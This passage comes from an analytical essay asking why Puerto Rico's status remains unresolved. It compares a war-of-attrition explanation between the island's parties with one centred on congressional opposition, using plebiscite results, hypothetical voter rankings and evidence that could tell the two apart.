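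Many Republicans have a partisan reason to refuse statehood. Pantojas-García writes that the party's leaders see it as a threat to the balance of power in Congress, and that Kamala Harris's win, with about three-quarters of the island's symbolic presidential vote in 2024, hardened their opposition. History Today's *Should Puerto Rico Become the 51st State?* reports that when the House was considering the Puerto Rico Status Act, Bruce Westerman, then the senior Republican on the House committee, made clear that the party did not intend to drop its long-standing opposition to statehood for territories. *At Rock Bottom*, an essay on the island's financial crisis, urges Congress to acknowledge its aversion to statehood.

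A senator who opposes statehood may also have to oppose a plebiscite that includes other options, because statehood could win. Suppose a senator would lose 10 if the island became a state and gain 2 if it became a separate country in free association. If those were the only options and the result took effect automatically, the senator would vote for the plebiscite only if statehood had less than a one-in-six chance of winning. A nonbinding plebiscite is much less risky. This may help explain why the money Congress set aside in 2014 was for a vote that would not have bound it.

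### How a disliked status can survive

A status that most voters dislike can survive because of how they rank the alternatives. In a hypothetical electorate, 47% of voters favour statehood, 41% the present commonwealth and 12% independence, and all the independence supporters prefer the commonwealth to statehood. In that case, 59% would say they were unhappy with the present status, but 53% would choose it over statehood. If statehood supporters also preferred it to independence, it would beat independence by 88% to 12%. The deadlock could last as long as these preferences do, without any side waiting for another to give in.

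This example helps explain why the first question in 2012 did not settle the matter, but it doesn't explain 2020, when 52.5% of voters chose immediate statehood in a yes-or-no vote. The status quo could survive that vote only because Congress, rather than the voters, makes the decision. Congress is therefore a more important part of the explanation than the island's divisions.

The timing of serious efforts to resolve the dispute also suggests that they depend on Washington. Pantojas-García counts two notable initiatives since 1959, both from presidents who were changing their policy towards Latin America. Kennedy endorsed a plebiscite in 1962, partly to reward the island's governor for help with the Alliance for Progress, a programme of aid and reform meant to counter the influence of the Cuban revolution. In 1989 George H. W. Bush asked Congress to let Puerto Ricans vote on their future,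 while also pursuing closer economic ties with the region. In a war of attrition between island parties, movement should instead follow changes in what those parties lose by waiting. The 1989 initiative is weaker evidence for Washington's role, though, because the parties had also asked Congress to act that year.

The rival explanation can also become circular. If the only evidence that senators prefer no change is that the Senate has made none, the explanation repeats the fact it is supposed to explain. The full Senate has not voted on any of the four status bills passed by the House, so there is no roll call on them to show what senators prefer. Senators' statements are better evidence because some predate the bills in question, but they cover only a few of the hundred members. Still, Congress's legal power to decide and the 60-vote requirement can be established without guessing at senators'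 motives.

### Whether senators are waiting for a consensus

Both explanations could be right if Congress is waiting for the island to agree. In that case, one party's concession would produce the consensus and Congress would act on it, so a contest between the parties would be the real cause of the delay. Garrett describes members of both parties as wanting a clear consensus. Murkowski argued in 2013 that the process should begin in Puerto Rico rather than in Washington, as it had in Alaska and Hawaii.

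*Should We Get Married or Continue Living Together?* makes a similar comparison. In Alaska 83.5% of voters approved statehood in 1958, and in Hawaii more than 93% did in 1959, while Puerto Ricans remain divided. But both votes took place after Congress had passed the laws admitting the two states, so they show that people there welcomed the offer, not that Congress had insisted on majorities of that size before making it.

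Senators could settle much of this by saying how they would vote if 80% of Puerto Ricans chose statehood in a fair plebiscite with high turnout. If 60 would vote for admission, division on the island is holding up the bill, and it makes sense to study which party might give in. If 41 or more would still refuse, even a complete surrender by the PPD would not bring statehood. The opposition of Lee and Graham, and Westerman's statement about his party, suggest that at least some Republicans are not waiting for a larger majority among Puerto Ricans.

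### Evidence that would favour each explanation

A concession on the island would be the clearest test. For example, the PPD might accept a ballot without the commonwealth option and promise to respect the result. If it conceded after years of growing losses and Congress then acted on the result, a war of attrition would explain both the concession and the action by Congress. If the Senate still held no vote after a concession, that would strongly support the explanation based on Congress. A status law passed over the PPD's objections would also support that explanation, because the status would have changed without either main party giving in.

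Darren Soto's bill, planned for 2027, will be a chance to watch for this. Delgado reports that it would leave out the present status. Even if every Democrat supported it, the bill would need votes from at least four Republican senators and Trump's signature, and Figueroa Cancel notes that Trump has spoken against admitting the island. The rival explanation therefore predicts that the bill will fail, whatever the parties in San Juan do.

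The bill's failure alone would be weak evidence, because a war-of-attrition model also predicts that nothing will happen in most years. The reason it failed would be more informative. If the PPD's opposition led senators to withdraw their support for the bill, the dispute on the island would matter more than the rival explanation implies. If the bill never reached a hearing, or failed for lack of Republican votes while the island's parties were close to agreement, Guerra-Pujol's two players would have little to do with the outcome.

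Internal party records could test the war of attrition more directly. Leaders trying to outlast a rival should discuss how long that rival can hold out, and should become more willing to settle as their own losses increase. Leaders who expect nothing from Congress would be more likely to discuss turnout at the next election. For now, the public evidence favours the explanation based on Congress. It accounts for the failure of agreements the parties reached, and for the two plebiscites in which one side stayed away and the winner still got nothing.
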